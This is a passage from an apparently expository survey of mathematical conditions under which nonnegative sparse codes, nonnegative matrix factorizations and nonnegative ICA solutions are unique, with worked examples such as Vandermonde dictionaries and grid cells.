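Donoho and Tanner first used neighborly polytopes for this problem in 2005, in a theorem about the nonnegative code with the smallest ℓ1 norm. In that theorem, the polytope also includes the origin, and every k atoms must form a face that does not contain the origin. For a single code h, Zhao's matching condition requires that the atoms h uses be linearly independent and that some vector y satisfy yᵀw = 1 for those atoms and yᵀw < 1 for all the others. If all atoms have the same inner product with u, every nonnegative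 code of x has the same ℓ1 norm. A code with the smallest norm is then unique only if x has no other nonnegative code, so the 2005 theorem gives a condition for the nonnegative code itself to be unique.

### Six atoms in five dimensions

The only 2-neighborly polytopes in two or three dimensions are triangles and tetrahedra, but in four dimensions they can have any number of corners. Using this requires five-dimensional data, since rescaling removes one dimension.

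Take the atoms w(t) = (1, t, t², t³, t⁴) for the whole numbers t from −2 to 3. The data point x = 2w(0) + w(1) = (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) uses two of them. We can use g = (0, 0, 1, −2, 1) to show that x has no other nonnegative code, because gᵀw(t) = t² − 2t³ + t⁴ = t²(t − 1)².

| t | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of x | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| gᵀw(t) | 36 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 36 |
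| Null vector v | 1 | −5 | 10 | −10 | 5 | −1 |

Since gᵀx = 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, any nonnegative code of x has zero weight on the four atoms where gᵀw(t) is positive. The other two atoms are linearly independent, so their weights must be 2 and 1.

The same argument works for any two atoms, at t₁ and t₂, with the polynomial (t − t₁)²(t − t₂)². For k atoms, the polynomial has degree 2k and therefore 2k + 1 coefficients. So in m = 2k + 1 dimensions, a dictionary of this kind, called a Vandermonde matrix, makes every nonnegative code with up to k nonzeros unique, however many atoms the dictionary has.

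### Why half the dimensions is the limit

The dictionary's null vectors give another test for uniqueness. All nonnegative codes with at most k nonzeros are unique exactly when every nonzero null vector has at least k + 1 positive and at least k + 1 negative entries. To see why this condition is sufficient, let h be such a code. Any other code for the same signal differs from h by a nonzero null vector, so it is smaller than h in at least k + 1 entries. Since h has at most k positive entries, at least one of those entries is zero in h and negative in the other code.

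In the example, every null vector is a multiple of v, which has three positive and three negative entries. The dictionary therefore passes the test for k = 2 but fails it for k = 3. We can see the failure by moving the negative entries to the other side of the equation:

5w(−1) + 10w(1) + w(3) = w(−2) + 10w(0) + 5w(2).

These two nonnegative codes represent the same data point. Each has three nonzero entries that sum to 16, so neither sparsity nor the ℓ1 norm distinguishes them.

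Wang and colleagues prove that, for any overcomplete dictionary, uniqueness for all nonnegative codes with k nonzeros requires at least 2k + 1 dimensions. This follows from the null-vector test. Any m + 1 atoms in m dimensions are linearly dependent, so some nonzero null vector has at most m + 1 nonzero entries. If m is at most 2k, that vector has at most 2k + 1 nonzero entries, so either the positive or the negative ones number k or fewer, and the dictionary fails the test.

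Donoho and Tanner reach the same limit with a Fourier dictionary, whose rows are a constant and the lowest-frequency sine and cosine waves. In their experiments, removing the constant row makes uniqueness fail drastically. The one-sided condition explains why. Each wave sums to zero over its full period, so without the constant row the atoms sum to zero, and we can add the same amount to every coefficient of any code without changing the signal.

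### What signed codes can achieve

If coefficients can have either sign, x always has infinitely many codes, so we need a rule to choose one. Plumbley's *Polar Polytopes and Recovery of Sparse Representations* gives the known limits for two such rules.

The first is to choose the sparsest code. Suppose that any m atoms are linearly independent, so that every nonzero null vector of the dictionary has at least m + 1 nonzero entries. Two different codes for the same signal, each with at most k nonzeros, differ by a nonzero null vector with at most 2k nonzeros, so they cannot both exist if 2k is less than m + 1. A signed code with fewer than (m + 1)/2 nonzeros is therefore the unique sparsest one.

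The second rule is to choose the code with the smallest ℓ1 norm, now the sum of absolute values. If the dictionary has at least two more atoms than dimensions and m is greater than 2, this rule can recover every signed code with k nonzeros only if k is at most (m + 1)/3. The relevant polytope has both w and −w as corners for every atom w, and the corners have to form faces for every combination of signs. Plumbley gives the example of three atoms in the plane, where the polytope is a hexagon and only 6 of the 12 pairs of non-opposite corners form a face.

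| Codes | Rule for finding the code | Most nonzeros for which it can always succeed in 101 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | Fewest nonzeros | 50 |
| Signed | Smallest ℓ1 norm | at most 34 |
| Nonnegative | Any nonnegative solution | 50 |

Compared with ℓ1 minimization, nonnegativity thus raises the limit from about a third of the dimensions to about half. It doesn't raise the limit compared with choosing the sparsest signed code, and when the number of dimensions is even, the nonnegative limit is slightly lower. In 100 dimensions, the limit is 50 nonzeros for the sparsest signed code and 49 for nonnegative codes.

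The main benefit is that we no longer have to search for a sparse code, although we still assume that the true code is sparse. Finding the sparsest signed code is NP-hard in general, whereas we can find a nonnegative solution with a linear program.

These are limits for the best dictionaries. For large random dictionaries with symmetrically distributed entries, Donoho and Tanner prove that almost all nonnegative codes with k nonzeros are unique if k is clearly below 2m − r, and almost none are unique if k is clearly above it.

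### A test that uses only pairs of atoms

Testing every set of k atoms is impractical for a large dictionary. *A Sparse and Non-Negative Solution of Ax=b is Necessarily Unique* (Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky, 2008) gives a sufficient condition based on coherence, the greatest similarity between any two atoms. If all the atoms lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane through the origin and a data point has a sufficiently sparse nonnegative code, that code is the only nonnegative one. The required sparsity depends on the coherence.

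A short argument gives a bound of this type. We again rescale the atoms so that their inner products with u equal one, which makes the entries of every null vector v sum to zero. The positive entries then account for half of ‖v‖₁, the sum of absolute values, and the negative entries for the other half. Let μ be the largest value of |wᵢᵀwⱼ|/‖wᵢ‖² for two different atoms. Taking the inner product of Wv = 0 with wᵢ gives

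|vᵢ| ≤ μ(‖v‖₁ − |vᵢ|),

so no entry can exceed μ/(1 + μ) times ‖v‖₁. It therefore takes at least (1 + μ)/(2μ) entries to make up either half. By the null-vector test, every nonnegative code with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 nonzeros is unique.

The bound is easy to compute but very conservative. With 400 atoms in 100 dimensions, μ can't be smaller than about 0.087, so the bound never covers more than six nonzeros, whereas the best dictionaries allow 49. Bruckstein and colleagues show that transforming the dictionary can reduce its coherence. Multiplying both sides of x = Wh by an invertible matrix leaves the set of codes unchanged, but the transformed atoms are still 400 vectors in 100 dimensions, so the limit of six still applies.

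Wang and colleagues prove a much stronger result for random dictionaries that have a row of ones and whose other entries are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For any fixed ratio of dimensions to atoms, a code can use a constant fraction of the atoms and still be unique, with probability approaching one as the dictionary grows. The coherence bound guarantees uniqueness only for a number of nonzeros that grows like the square root of the number of dimensions. Wang and colleagues' result also holds when there are more than twice as many atoms as dimensions, where dictionaries with normally distributed entries fail the one-sided condition.

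### Least squares without a penalty

With noise, the data point is x = Wh + e, and there may be no exact nonnegative code. Common approaches balance the fitting error against the ℓ1 norm, or minimize the ℓ1 norm subject to a limit on the error. Slawski and Hein (2011) noted that, given the noiseless results, it might be possible to drop the ℓ1 norm. Nonnegative least squares omits it and chooses the nonnegative code z that minimizes ‖Wz − x‖.

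Kueng and Jung (2016), in *Robust Nonnegative Sparse Recovery and the Nullspace Property of 0/1 Measurements*, prove that its error is at most a constant times ‖e‖ for every nonnegative code with at most k nonzeros, if W satisfies both the one-sided condition and the robust null space property. The latter is also used to guarantee ℓ1 recovery of signed codes. It implies that in every nonzero null vector of W, the k largest absolute values add up to less than the sum of the others, and it places a similar requirement on vectors that W maps close to zero.

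The one-sided direction u makes the penalty unnecessary because the fitting error already limits the size of the code. The inner product of u with Wz is a weighted sum of the entries of z, with positive weights. If Wz is close to Wh, the weighted sums for z and h must also be close, so z can't fit the data well and be much larger than h. The user also doesn't have to know the noise level, which the standard method of minimizing the ℓ1 norm subject to an error limit requires.

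For random 0/1 dictionaries, Kueng and Jung show that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(r/k) is enough with high probability. When the dictionary is large, this is more than the 2k + 1 dimensions that uniqueness requires.

Zarucha and Jung (2024), in *Non-negative Sparse Recovery at Minimal Sampling Rate*, close this gap in one sense. They prove that if all nonnegative codes with at most k nonzeros are unique, then nonnegative least squares is robust, meaning its error is at most a constant times the noise. Vandermonde dictionaries therefore give robust recovery in 2k + 1 dimensions, in polynomial time. But the constant depends on the dictionary and can be very large.

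In a Fourier dictionary with m = 3 and 100 atoms, the atoms are the corners of a regular polygon on a circle of radius one. Every corner is a face, so each code that uses a single atom is unique. But the midpoint between a corner's two neighbors is only 0.002 away from that corner. If noise moves the data point there, least squares can return half of each neighbor and none of the true atom, an error in the code about 600 times as large as the noise. With 10 atoms, the noise would have to be about 0.19 to cause the same mistake. Adding atoms to this dictionary never destroys uniqueness, but it makes the true code harder to distinguish from its neighbors.

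## What does a sparsity constraint add to a nonnegative factorization?

The uniqueness theorems for NMF depend on exact zeros, because nonnegativity blocks a change to a factor only where it would make a zero entry negative. When a factorization isn't unique, asking for more zeros helps if the true factors are sparse. If they aren't, a sparsity constraint can still leave a single solution, but it will be the wrong one. Gillis and Rajkó point out that dictionaries for photographs of faces are typically dense, like those for hyperspectral images.

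### Choosing a level of sparseness

Counting zeros leads to hard combinatorial problems. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, instead compares two norms. For a nonzero vector x with n entries,

sparseness(x) = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1).

Hoyer's sparseness measure, which is based on the ratio of a vector's L1 norm to its L2 norm, is 1 if only one entry is nonzero and 0 if all entries have the same size. The user chooses a level for the columns of W, the rows of H, or both, and the algorithm looks for the best-fitting nonnegative factors with exactly those levels. After each step, it replaces every constrained vector with the nearest nonnegative vector that has the required norms. This nearest vector is unique except in ties, and Hoyer's procedure finds it, but that does not make the factorization unique.

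The three-pixel example from the first section shows what the constraint can do. With only the images (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3), each possible atom has the form (1 − t, t, 1), up to scale. One atom has t between 0 and 1/3, and the other has t between 2/3 and 1. If both atoms must have the same sparseness, each level in the possible range leaves exactly one dictionary:

| Required sparseness | First atom | Second atom | Shares of the two atoms in (2, 1, 3) |
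|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 67%, 33% |
| 0.28 | (5, 1, 6) | (1, 5, 6) | 75%, 25% |
| 0.18 | (2, 1, 3) | (1, 2, 3) | 100%, 0% |

All three dictionaries fit exactly. The constraint makes the answer unique, but the user's number determines which answer it is.

With more atoms, the constraint may not reduce the solutions to a finite number. Suppose r equals the rank of X and all entries of W and H are positive. Apart from rescaling, the factors can then move in r² − r independent directions, while Hoyer's constraints add at most 2r equations. With four atoms, there are 12 directions and at most 8 equations, so infinitely many solutions normally have the same fit and the same sparseness.

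Zeros could block these movements, but a vector can have any sparseness below 1 without containing a zero. The vector (10, 1, 1, 1) has sparseness 0.72, while (1, 1, 1, 0), which does contain a zero, has only 0.27. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses this sparseness measure because rescaling a vector doesn't change it, but notes that it arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity.

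In Hoyer's experiments, the features depended on which factor was made sparse and how sparse it was. On the face photographs that Lee and Seung used, atoms with sparseness 0.8 looked like parts of faces, and atoms with sparseness 0.2 looked like whole faces. Requiring sparseness 0.8 of the coefficients instead of the atoms also gave whole faces. On a second, less carefully aligned set of faces, plain NMF found whole faces, and raising the atoms' sparseness from 0.5 to 0.75 produced parts, though Hoyer reports that the exact level made little difference. On patches of natural images, requiring sparse coefficients changed the features from round blobs to oriented edges, which resemble the features that early visual areas of the brain use. The constraint can thus produce more useful features, but the photographs alone did not determine whether faces were divided into parts.

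Another common approach adds an ℓ1 penalty to the fitting error, but this can also favor a wrong factorization. For signed dictionaries, *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019) shows that the true dictionary may not minimize the ℓ1 norm of the codes, even for simple data.

### Making the data sparser first

A scaled data point with a zero lies on a wall of the orthant, so every simplex that contains the data and stays inside the orthant must touch the wall there. *Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Data Preprocessing* (Gillis, 2012) states a uniqueness theorem based on such zeros. The theorem assumes that X has rank and nonnegative rank r, and that r data points each have r − 1 zeros, in rows of X with different patterns of zeros.

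The theorem is correct for three atoms if we also assume that no row of X is all zeros and that none of the r data points is a multiple of another. With four or more atoms, rows with different patterns can still be linearly dependent, and the theorem can fail. For example, the data points (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) meet its conditions, but (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) can replace the first of them as an atom. The theorem holds if the r − 1 rows are also required to be linearly independent. The r data points are then the atoms, so the result covers only separable data.

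Most data have fewer zeros, and Gillis's method creates more before factorizing. It subtracts from each data point a nonnegative combination of the others, chosen to make the remainder as short as possible without making any entry negative. In matrix form, it replaces X with X(I − B), where B is nonnegative with zeros on its diagonal. If no data point is a multiple of another, I − B has a nonnegative inverse. Any NMF X(I − B) = WH′ then gives

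X = W · H′(I − B)⁻¹,

which is an NMF of the original data with the same dictionary. The reverse is not true, because some dictionaries that fit X don't fit the sparser data. The preprocessing can therefore only shrink the set of solutions.

In the three-pixel example, subtracting half of (1, 2, 3) from (2, 1, 3) leaves (1.5, 0, 1.5), and subtracting half of (2, 1, 3) from (1, 2, 3) leaves (0, 1.5, 1.5), so the method recovers the true atoms. But it fails on the two-substance mixture from the section on partial knowledge. The pure spectra there are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and the method returns spectra proportional to (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3, 0.7). For rank-two data, the method always returns the outermost pair of atoms that nonnegativity allows, whether or not they are the true atoms. It can replace the true atoms with sparser ones even when the true atoms are in the data.

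Some problems have no single sparsest answer. In one of Gillis's examples, the data form a square with sides of length 2, and the orthant's slice is a square around it with sides of length 8. Infinitely many triangles fit between the two squares. Full preprocessing would enlarge the inner square until it filled the outer one, producing the 4 × 4 matrix from the earlier sections, which needs four atoms. Gillis therefore subtracts only the largest fraction of XB for which three atoms are still enough.

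Exactly eight triangles then remain. The four sparsest are equally sparse and differ only by quarter turns, so there is no reasonable basis for choosing among them. Gillis proves that for an m × n matrix whose rank and nonnegative rank are both 3, this method leaves at most m + n solutions if the fully preprocessed data have at least four corners. For higher ranks, it is a conjecture that the number of solutions is always finite.

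The method is also sensitive to noise. It turns (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) into (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) by subtracting the second vector from the first. If noise makes the first entry of (0, 0, 1) even slightly positive, any subtraction would create a negative entry, so the method changes nothing. Gillis handles this by allowing small negative entries.

### Recognizing a facet by its points

In *Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, Abdolali and Gillis (2020) find the dictionary from the pattern that zeros in the codes produce in the data. As with the minimum-volume criterion, the data lie in the convex hull of the atoms, which may have negative entries. If the atoms are linearly independent, all data points whose codes are zero for a given atom lie on the facet opposite that atom. With three atoms, these facets are the sides of a triangle.

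Let d be the rank of X, and suppose the hull has d − 1 dimensions, as it does for data scaled to sum to one. The facet-based condition requires a number s, at least d, such that:

1. No atom lies in the convex hull of the others.
2. Every code is nonnegative and sums to one.
3. Every facet of the atoms' hull contains at least s distinct data points, which span that facet.
4. Every other facet of the data's own hull contains fewer than s distinct data points.

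Any facet of the data's hull contains at least d − 1 data points, since it takes that many to span it. An additional point can therefore distinguish a true facet from an accidental one. In a plane, for example, any two points lie on a line, but a third point on the same line suggests that the alignment is not accidental.

Abdolali and Gillis prove that any two exact factorizations that satisfy the condition have the same atoms. The third requirement makes every facet of the atoms' hull a facet of the data's hull. Suppose two factorizations with different atoms met the condition, with thresholds s₁ ≤ s₂. Some facet of the second hull would not be a facet of the first, and it would contain at least s₂ data points. But the condition on the first factorization requires such a facet to contain fewer than s₁ points, which is a contradiction. Larger hulls still fit the data exactly, but they fail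 the condition.

The six arrangements of 1, α and 0 show how this condition differs from the sufficiently scattered condition (SSC). They form a hexagon with three sides along the true triangle and three that cut off its corners. Adding the midpoint of a side puts another point on that side but doesn't change the hexagon, so it can't affect the SSC or the smallest enclosing triangle.

| Codes | Points on each true side | Points on each cut | SSC? | Facet-based condition? |
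|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six arrangements, α = 0.3 | 2 | 2 | yes | no |
| Same, plus midpoints of the true sides | 3 | 2 | yes | yes |
| Six arrangements, α = 0.7, plus midpoints of the true sides | 3 | 2 | no | yes |
| Six arrangements, α = 0.3, plus midpoints of the cuts | 2 | 3 | yes | no |

In the third row, the minimum-volume criterion selects the upside-down triangle, while counting points finds the true one. In the fourth row, counting points selects the upside-down triangle because the added codes happen to line up, even though they contain no zeros. Counting points depends on alignments coming from absent atoms, which is plausible when many codes contain zeros and their other values vary randomly.

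Separable data don't automatically meet the condition, because the atoms alone account for only d − 1 points on each facet when r = d. Abdolali and Gillis note that a small change to the third requirement would cover such data.

Nonnegativity makes facets easier to identify than sparsity alone does. Abdolali and Gillis cite a theorem by Cohen and Gillis for sparse codes of either sign. For ten atoms and at most nine nonzeros per code, it requires 81 data points on each hyperplane spanned by nine atoms, with any nine of those points linearly independent. The facet-based condition requires ten. The theorems differ in their other assumptions, but nonnegativity helps because it puts all the data on one side of each true facet, so one can ignore every hyperplane that cuts through the data.

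### Finding the facets in practice

Listing all facets of the data's hull can take exponential time. Abdolali and Gillis therefore also propose a greedy method:

1. Find a hyperplane that has the data on one side and as many points on it as possible, within a tolerance for noise.
2. Exclude that facet by requiring later hyperplanes to stay away from the average of its points.
3. Repeat until all facets are found, and take the corners where they intersect as the atoms.

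The first step is a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each data point. Without noise, and with suitable settings, the method provably recovers the atoms if the solver finds an optimal hyperplane each time. Solving these programs is NP-hard in general, but the solver often finds good hyperplanes quickly, even when it can't prove they are optimal. Abdolali and Gillis leave robustness to noise as an open theoretical question.

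The synthetic tests used 30 points on each facet and 10 others. Without noise, the greedy method perfectly recovered dictionaries of three, four, five and seven atoms, even when no data point came close to consisting of a single atom. The competing methods became less accurate as the atoms were mixed more heavily. The greedy method was also the most accurate in almost all of the noisy tests. It even recovered the atoms perfectly when 100 random outliers were added to 100 clean points, because random outliers rarely lie on a common facet. These tests favor the method because the data were generated to satisfy its condition.

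Real images gave mixed results. The table shows the average angle between the recovered spectra and reference spectra, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Image | Successive nonnegative projection | Minimum volume | Greedy facet method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samson | 2.78 | 2.58 | 2.97 |
| Jasper Ridge | 22.27 | 6.03 | 4.82 |

The reference spectra are estimates. Abdolali and Gillis also tuned their method's settings for each image, and for the minimum-volume method they used the best result from careful earlier tuning.

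### More atoms than the rank

The facet-based condition also allows r to exceed the rank of X. When it does, the SSC theorems do not apply, and the minimum-volume criterion cannot distinguish between dictionaries with linearly dependent atoms, because det(WᵀW) is zero for all of them. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of WᵀW before taking the determinant gives a usable method, but Abdolali and Gillis know of no identifiability guarantee for it.

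They tested this case on 200 slightly noisy mixtures of the four columns of the 4 × 4 matrix of rank 3, which are the corners of a square. When no atom could make up more than 70% of a mixture, the relative error was 0.029 for minimum volume and 0.018 for the facet method. With a limit of 60%, the errors were 0.485 and 0.017. Minimum volume had found a smaller quadrilateral that also explained the data well.

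The condition has two limitations that become more serious as atoms are added. First, the data must cover every facet of the atoms' hull, and there can be far more facets than atoms. With data of rank 5, for example, 40 atoms can form a hull with 740 facets. Second, the condition identifies only the dictionary, so a data point may still have several codes.

An overcomplete dictionary may also contain an atom that lies inside the hull of the others, a case the facet-based condition excludes. Without a sparsity constraint on the nonnegative codes, such an atom is redundant because the others can reproduce it. Nadisic, Vandaele and colleagues (2020) show in *Sparse Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that sparsity can make the atom identifiable.

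Suppose the atoms are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and their average (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and each data point uses at most two of them. The average requires all three unit vectors, so if it appears in the data and no two other data points can produce it, it must be an atom.

The general theorem assumes that each code has at most k nonzero entries and that every atom appears alone in some data point. If no atom is a nonnegative combination of k other data points, the dictionary is unique up to order and scale. Each atom is in the data and cannot be reproduced from k other data points, so every valid dictionary must include it. Since a dictionary has only r atoms, it can contain no others.

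The assumption can fail by coincidence. In the example, (⅔, ⅙, ⅙) and (0, ½, ½) are valid data points, and their average is the fourth atom. But if the positions of the nonzero entries are random and their values follow a continuous distribution, such coincidences have probability zero. Then it is enough for k to be less than the rank of X and for no atom to be a nonnegative combination of k other atoms.

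But sparsity makes the computation harder. Ordinary separable NMF takes polynomial time, while Nadisic and colleagues prove that the sparse version is NP-complete for every fixed k of at least 2. Their algorithm avoids this difficulty when the uniqueness assumption holds and k is fixed. It finds the corners of the hull, then collects points that no k of the selected points can reproduce, and finally discards candidates that are mixtures of k others.

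Sparsity and nonnegativity together can therefore identify more atoms than the rank of the data, but both theorems make strong assumptions. The facet-based theorem requires every atom to be a corner of the hull, and the sparse separable theorem requires every atom to appear alone in the data. Neither theorem covers an atom that lies inside the hull and occurs only in mixtures.

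## When does requiring nonnegative sources fix a rotation?

We can make an assumption about how the codes vary together instead of assuming that they are sparse. Signal-processing researchers call each row of H a source, such as the loudness of one instrument over time, and they call W the mixing matrix. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers statistically independent sources from their mixtures. Nonnegative ICA is a form of semi-NMF because it requires the sources to be nonnegative but lets W have entries of either sign. It relies on assumptions about the sources' statistics instead of the minimum-volume criterion.

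### Whitening leaves only a rotation

Suppose the r sources are uncorrelated and the atoms are linearly independent. We can rescale the atoms so that every source has variance one. Whitening means finding a matrix F such that the r coordinates of Fx are uncorrelated with variance one. Since x = Wh, the covariance matrix of Fx is (FW)(FW)ᵀ. This must equal the identity, so FW is orthogonal. The whitened data are therefore the true sources after an unknown rotation, possibly with a reflection. Apart from scaling, an invertible Q has r² − r degrees of freedom, and whitening removes half of them.

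Ordinary ICA also often starts with whitening, which *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) shows reduces the problem to finding a single rotation matrix. It then looks for the rotation that makes the outputs independent. This fails for Gaussian sources, because independent Gaussian sources with equal variance have the same joint distribution after any rotation. For other sources, mixing brings the distribution closer to a Gaussian, so many algorithms look for the rotation whose outputs are least Gaussian.

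Nonnegative ICA looks for a rotation that makes every output nonnegative. Whitening usually subtracts the mean, but here it must not, because that would move the origin to the middle of the data, and no rotation could then make all the outputs nonnegative.

### Plumbley's theorem

Plumbley (2002) showed in *Conditions for nonnegative independent component analysis* that such a rotation must recover the sources if they are independent, nonnegative and well grounded, meaning that each source falls below any given positive number with positive probability. Under these conditions, if Q is an orthogonal matrix, Qh is nonnegative with probability one only if Q is a permutation.

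If two sources are both uniform on [0, 1], their possible values fill a square with one corner at the origin and two sides along the axes. Whitening enlarges the square and turns it around that corner by an unknown angle. The sides that meet at the origin form a right angle, as do the edges of the nonnegative quadrant, so the square fits in the quadrant only if those sides lie along the axes. This can happen in two ways, one for each order of the sources.

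Because the sources are independent and well grounded, some data points have a sizable first source and a second source as close to zero as we like, and others have the reverse. The directions of the data points therefore span the whole right angle, even if the data don't fill a square, and any other rotation moves some points out of the nonnegative quadrant.

The same idea works for any number of sources. If a row of Q had a negative jth entry, that row's output would be negative at data points where source j is sizable and all the others are tiny. So Q has no negative entries. Its inverse is its transpose, which has none either, so Q must be a permutation by the lemma from the first section. This argument needs data points that are almost pure, so the theorem relies on approximate separability. Separable codes alone don't make an NMF unique, but here whitening ensures that Q⁻¹ is nonnegative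 whenever Q is.

### Dense sources

Uniform sources are not sparse. Each is exactly zero with probability zero and averages half its maximum, so practically every data point uses every component. A sparsity criterion would even choose the wrong rotation. If we turn the two sources by an angle θ of up to 45 degrees, the average ℓ1 norm of the outputs is

cos θ · (1 + tan²θ/3)

times a constant. This is largest at the true sources and falls steadily to about 94% of that value at 45 degrees, where both outputs are equal mixtures. Nonnegativity rules out this rotation because one of the outputs is proportional to the difference between the sources, which is negative half the time.

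Ordinary ICA could also identify these sources, because they are independent and a nonnegative variable can't be Gaussian. In Plumbley's setting, nonnegativity therefore simplifies the search but doesn't make any additional sources identifiable. It can make additional sources identifiable only when the sources are not independent.

### Turning the data into the orthant

With a finite sample, there may be no rotation that makes every output nonnegative, even without noise. Two independent sources observed at 500 points typically have a chance correlation of about 0.045, positive or negative. Whitening removes this correlation, which moves the angle between the source axes about 2.6 degrees away from 90. If the angle becomes wider, no rotation can fit the data into the nonnegative quadrant. Algorithms therefore minimize the sum of the squares of the negative outputs.

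In a workshop talk, Plumbley (2002), in *Non-Negative and Geodesic approaches to Independent Component Analysis*, described a method that turns two coordinates at a time:

1. For each pair of outputs, compute a "torque." A data point with one positive and one negative output pulls the axes toward itself, with a strength equal to the product of the two outputs' sizes. Points on opposite sides of the quadrant pull in opposite directions.
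2. Take the pair with the largest torque and turn it by the angle that minimizes the squared negative outputs.
3. Repeat until every torque is close to zero.

Another of his methods, geodesic search, turns all the coordinates at once in the direction of steepest descent. In *Non-negative Independent Component Analysis Algorithm Based on 2D Givens Rotations*, Ouedraogo, Souloumiac and Jutten (2010) compared the computation needed for geodesic search and for their own pairwise method. For n data points and r sources, turning every pair of coordinates once takes about 5r(r − 1)n operations, while one geodesic step takes about 4r²n. The pairwise method takes fewer operations when there are fewer than five sources, and the two take a similar number when there are more.

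An earlier type of update rule had no general proof of convergence, and *A "nonnegative PCA" algorithm for independent component analysis* (2004) only conjectured that it would find the sources from reasonable starting points. In *Blind Separation of Positive Sources by Globally Convergent Gradient Search*, Oja and Plumbley (2004) proved that a gradient search over orthogonal matrices converges globally, so whitening avoids the difficulty of general NMF.

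### Sources that stay away from zero

If both sources are uniform on [q, 1 + q], the square no longer touches the axes. The data point closest in direction to the first axis is (1 + q, q), so any rotation of up to arctan(q/(1 + q)) in either direction keeps all the data in the quadrant. After the largest such rotation, each output contains the wrong source at q/(1 + q) times the strength of the right one.

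| Offset q | Largest permitted rotation | Relative strength of the wrong source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0 |
| 0.25 | 11.3° | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 18.4° | 0.33 |
| 1 | 26.6° | 0.50 |
| 2 | 33.7° | 0.67 |

Raj, Wilson and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Ungrounded Independent Non-Negative Factor Analysis* with three uniform sources and a little noise. Nonnegative ICA separated the sources reasonably well when the offset q was 0 but became less accurate as q grew. They argue that real data often have such an offset. They propose subtracting from each observed coordinate its smallest value, separating the sources, and then adding the offset back. This kept the results stable up to q = 2.

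The remedy requires a nonnegative dictionary, which rules out signed atoms. For example, if an observed coordinate is the difference between the two sources, its smallest value is −1, but its value when both sources are at their minimum is 0. Subtracting the smallest value would therefore shift the data by the wrong amount.

### Responses that are not independent

*Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks* (Pehlevan, Mohan and Chklovskii, 2017) restates the problem in terms of inner products. Because FW is orthogonal, the inner product of two whitened data points equals that of their sources, so we can look for nonnegative vectors with the same inner products as the whitened data. This step requires the sources to be uncorrelated, but they need not be independent. From this formulation, the paper derives a two-layer neural network in which each connection changes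 according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. *Biologically plausible single-layer networks for nonnegative independent component analysis* (Lipshutz, Pehlevan and Chklovskii, 2020) reduces the network to one layer.

Neuroscientists face a similar question when they interpret single neurons. Let each column of H hold the responses of r neurons in one situation. Many theories of efficient coding determine only the inner products between these columns. Replacing H with OH, where O is any orthogonal matrix, preserves these products. If OH is nonnegative for some O that isn't a permutation, such a theory doesn't determine what each neuron responds to.

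Dorrell, Latham and Whittington prove in *Convex Efficient Coding* that only permutations are possible if the responses are spread widely enough. Let m be the average response vector, with positive entries, and let F be a positive definite matrix whose diagonal entries are m₁², …, mᵣ². The points m + v with vᵀF⁻¹v = 1 form an ellipsoid. Its i-th coordinate ranges from 0 to 2mᵢ, so it touches every wall of the orthant. The theorem requires that, for at least one choice of F,

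- the convex hull of the responses contains the ellipsoid, and
- any vector that has a nonnegative inner product with every response, and a zero inner product with some point of the ellipsoid, lies along a coordinate axis.

For the proof, let o be a row of O. If oᵀh is nonnegative for every response, it is nonnegative on the ellipsoid, where its smallest value is oᵀm − √(oᵀFo). Therefore (oᵀm)² ≥ oᵀFo. Summing over all rows gives ‖m‖² on the left, because O preserves length, and the sum of F's diagonal entries on the right, which is also ‖m‖². Every inequality must then be an equality, so each row has a zero inner product with some point of the ellipsoid. By the second requirement, each row lies along an axis, and O is a permutation.

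If every neuron has an average response of one and F is the identity, the ellipsoid is a ball, and its cone is the round cone of the sufficiently scattered condition (SSC). The theorem allows many other shapes. It also doesn't depend on the units in which we measure each neuron's activity, since rescaling a neuron rescales the ellipsoid too. The SSC does depend on these units, as the section on minimum volume showed.

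The theorem covers dependent sources, but combining it with whitening still requires them to be uncorrelated. If the true sources are correlated, FW is not orthogonal, and no rotation of the whitened data recovers them. (The same paper has a theorem about autoencoders that allows correlated sources, which the next section covers.)

### Grid cells

Dorrell and his coauthors apply the theorem to grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at any point on a regular lattice. Grid cells come in modules, each with its own lattice spacing. The authors want to explain why each neuron belongs to one module instead of responding to a mixture of two lattices. They tested the condition on two hypothetical cells from different modules. When one lattice frequency was close to a whole-number multiple of the other, the condition failed, and they found a rotation that kept the responses nonnegative. Otherwise,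 the condition held.

A one-dimensional version shows why the ratio matters. Suppose two cells at position x fire at rates 1 + cos x and 1 + cos 3x. The second rate equals the first times (2 cos x − 1)², so the second cell is silent whenever the first is. This factor is never more than nine, so the directions of the responses span only 83.7 degrees, and the responses can be rotated by up to 6.3 degrees and stay nonnegative. If we replace 3 with √2, the two waves come close to every combination of phases as x increases. The responses then fill a square, as two independent sources would, and any rotation would make some of them negative.

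The condition as stated is not necessary, although the paper conjectures that it may be. The rates 1 + cos x and 1 + cos 2x fail it, because their convex hull touches one wall only at (0, 2), where no suitable ellipsoid can touch. But each cell fires somewhere while the other is silent, so O can't have a negative entry and must be a permutation. The proof still works if the cone of the responses, rather than their convex hull, contains the ellipsoid, and the example satisfies this weaker condition.

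Applying the theorem to real grid cells also assumes that the brain's code is optimal in the way the theory describes. If it isn't, nothing fixes the inner products, and the theorem does not explain why the modules are separate.

### Contrastive learning

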